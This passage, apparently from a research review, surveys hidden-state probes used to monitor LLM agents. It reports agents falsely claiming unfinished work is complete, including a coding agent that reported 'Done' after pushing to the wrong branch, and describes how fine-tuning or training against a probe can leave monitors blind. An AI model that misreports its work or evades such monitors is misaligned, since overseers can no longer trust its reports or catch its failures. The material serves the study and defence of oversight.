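A monitor could also check an agent's claims against its hidden states, which would help because agents often fail to report unfinished work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that when a review was incomplete, agents claimed it was complete in 52.8 percent of runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5 percent.

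*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden states for this purpose in decision models, which choose among listed options, such as "stop" or "continue", in a single pass. These models receive the agent's own record of its actions and the latest observation, and the two can conflict. In one example, the record said the agent had turned on the Wi-Fi, but the screen still showed it as off. The decision model gave stopping a probability of 0.65.

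The researchers built pairs of such situations for phone apps, household tasks and WebShop. The record claims success in both versions, but the observation shows success in one and failure in the other. When the action had failed, the four models tested in every environment still stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53 to 100 percent of cases.

On phone screens, linear probes in the middle layers detected whether the last action had worked with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for the open models' own outputs. The probes could not have reached this score by recognising difficult situations, because each situation appears once with success and once with failure. On the household and shopping tasks the probes scored 1.00, but so did a classifier that read only the text, because failures there leave obvious phrases such as "Nothing happens."

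Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also copied hidden states between paired runs to see at which layers each input affects the decision. In a 32-layer model, the observation had most of its effect by layer 24, while the claim had only about a quarter of its effect by then. The middle layers therefore show the evidence more clearly than the final output does.

They used the probe to veto some of the model's choices. When the model chooses to stop, move on or buy, and the probe's estimate of the chance that the last action worked is too low, the harness takes the best other option. The table shows the percentage of tasks that live agents completed when 30 to 40 percent of actions failed silently. The random vetoes were about as frequent as the probe's.

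| Check before the decision | Phone simulator | Household tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Random vetoes | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |
| Asking the model if the action worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
| Probe | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |

The comparison with random vetoes matters most for household tasks, where a veto makes the agent repeat its last action. Repeating the action usually helped because most of the checked actions had failed. The probe's three-point lead over random vetoes could be due to chance. Asking the model directly worked as well as the probe except in WebShop, where it did worse than using no check.

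This probe detects whether the latest action took effect, not whether the whole task is complete. In the invented run, it might detect an unsaved edit, but not that two of the five fixes are missing. A broader check would need a probe for each requirement, or for properties such as whether the program passes its tests, which Silva and colleagues' probes could partly detect. Their scores also come from comparing runs of different tasks, so they may overstate how well the probes would judge a single run. No published study appears to have compared such probes with coding agents' claims of success.

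Where tests exist, running them is more reliable than probing. It is harder to catch a false claim when the tests pass. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but had pushed them to a different branch from the one the pull request used. If the model never detected the mismatch, its hidden states would contain no sign of the failure for a probe to find.

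Probes are not always better than simpler signals. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tried to detect wrong tool calls by three open models. In ordinary runs, the probes scored 0.62 to 0.70, while the entropy of the model's token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty about word choices, scored 0.72 to 0.80. When an attacker's text posed as system instructions, one probe fell to 0.43, below chance, while entropy stayed at 0.76. Only this last gap was statistically significant. The probes may have been at a disadvantage because they used only the final layer and about a thousand training examples across all three models.

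### Whether a probe survives further training

Developers often update their models, and an update can change the hidden states that a probe was trained on. None of the studies below tested a probe for progress or failure, but they show what could go wrong.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to later versions, some with ordinary instruction training and some trained on long reasoning traces. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.03 on the main test set and 0.05 on another.

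Such a rotation often leaves a probe's ranking of runs nearly unchanged. If two groups of runs lie along a line and that line turns by 30 degrees, a probe that still uses the old direction measures cos 30°, or 87 percent, of the distance between them. But a fixed threshold could still let through too many runs or too few, which the AUROC would not show.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that fine-tuning a model often made probes of its hidden states unreliable, although the probes mostly kept working after quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision. Fine-tuning affected probes for private information most, while those for refusals were fairly stable. Duan recommends testing every monitor again after fine-tuning. The risk is greater when developers train a model to get a good score from a probe. In *Alignment via Training Against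 Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the hidden states shifted until a fixed probe no longer detected the harmful outputs, so the probe had to be refitted during training.

How well a probe works may also depend on where it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for a text's authorship transferred well between base models and their trained versions when they read the text's own tokens. At the position where the model forms its answer, training had reorganised the authorship information and, in some models, made it harder to read. Monitors for agents tend to read close to that position, at the end of an action or just before a decision.

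A new task or harness can cause similar problems without any training. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues fitted their WebShop probe to constructed examples instead of the agent's own runs, the probe blocked 95 percent of purchases, and the agent's success rate fell from 8.5 to 2.5 percent. Fitting the probe to 480 situations from the agent's own runs produced the gain in the table.
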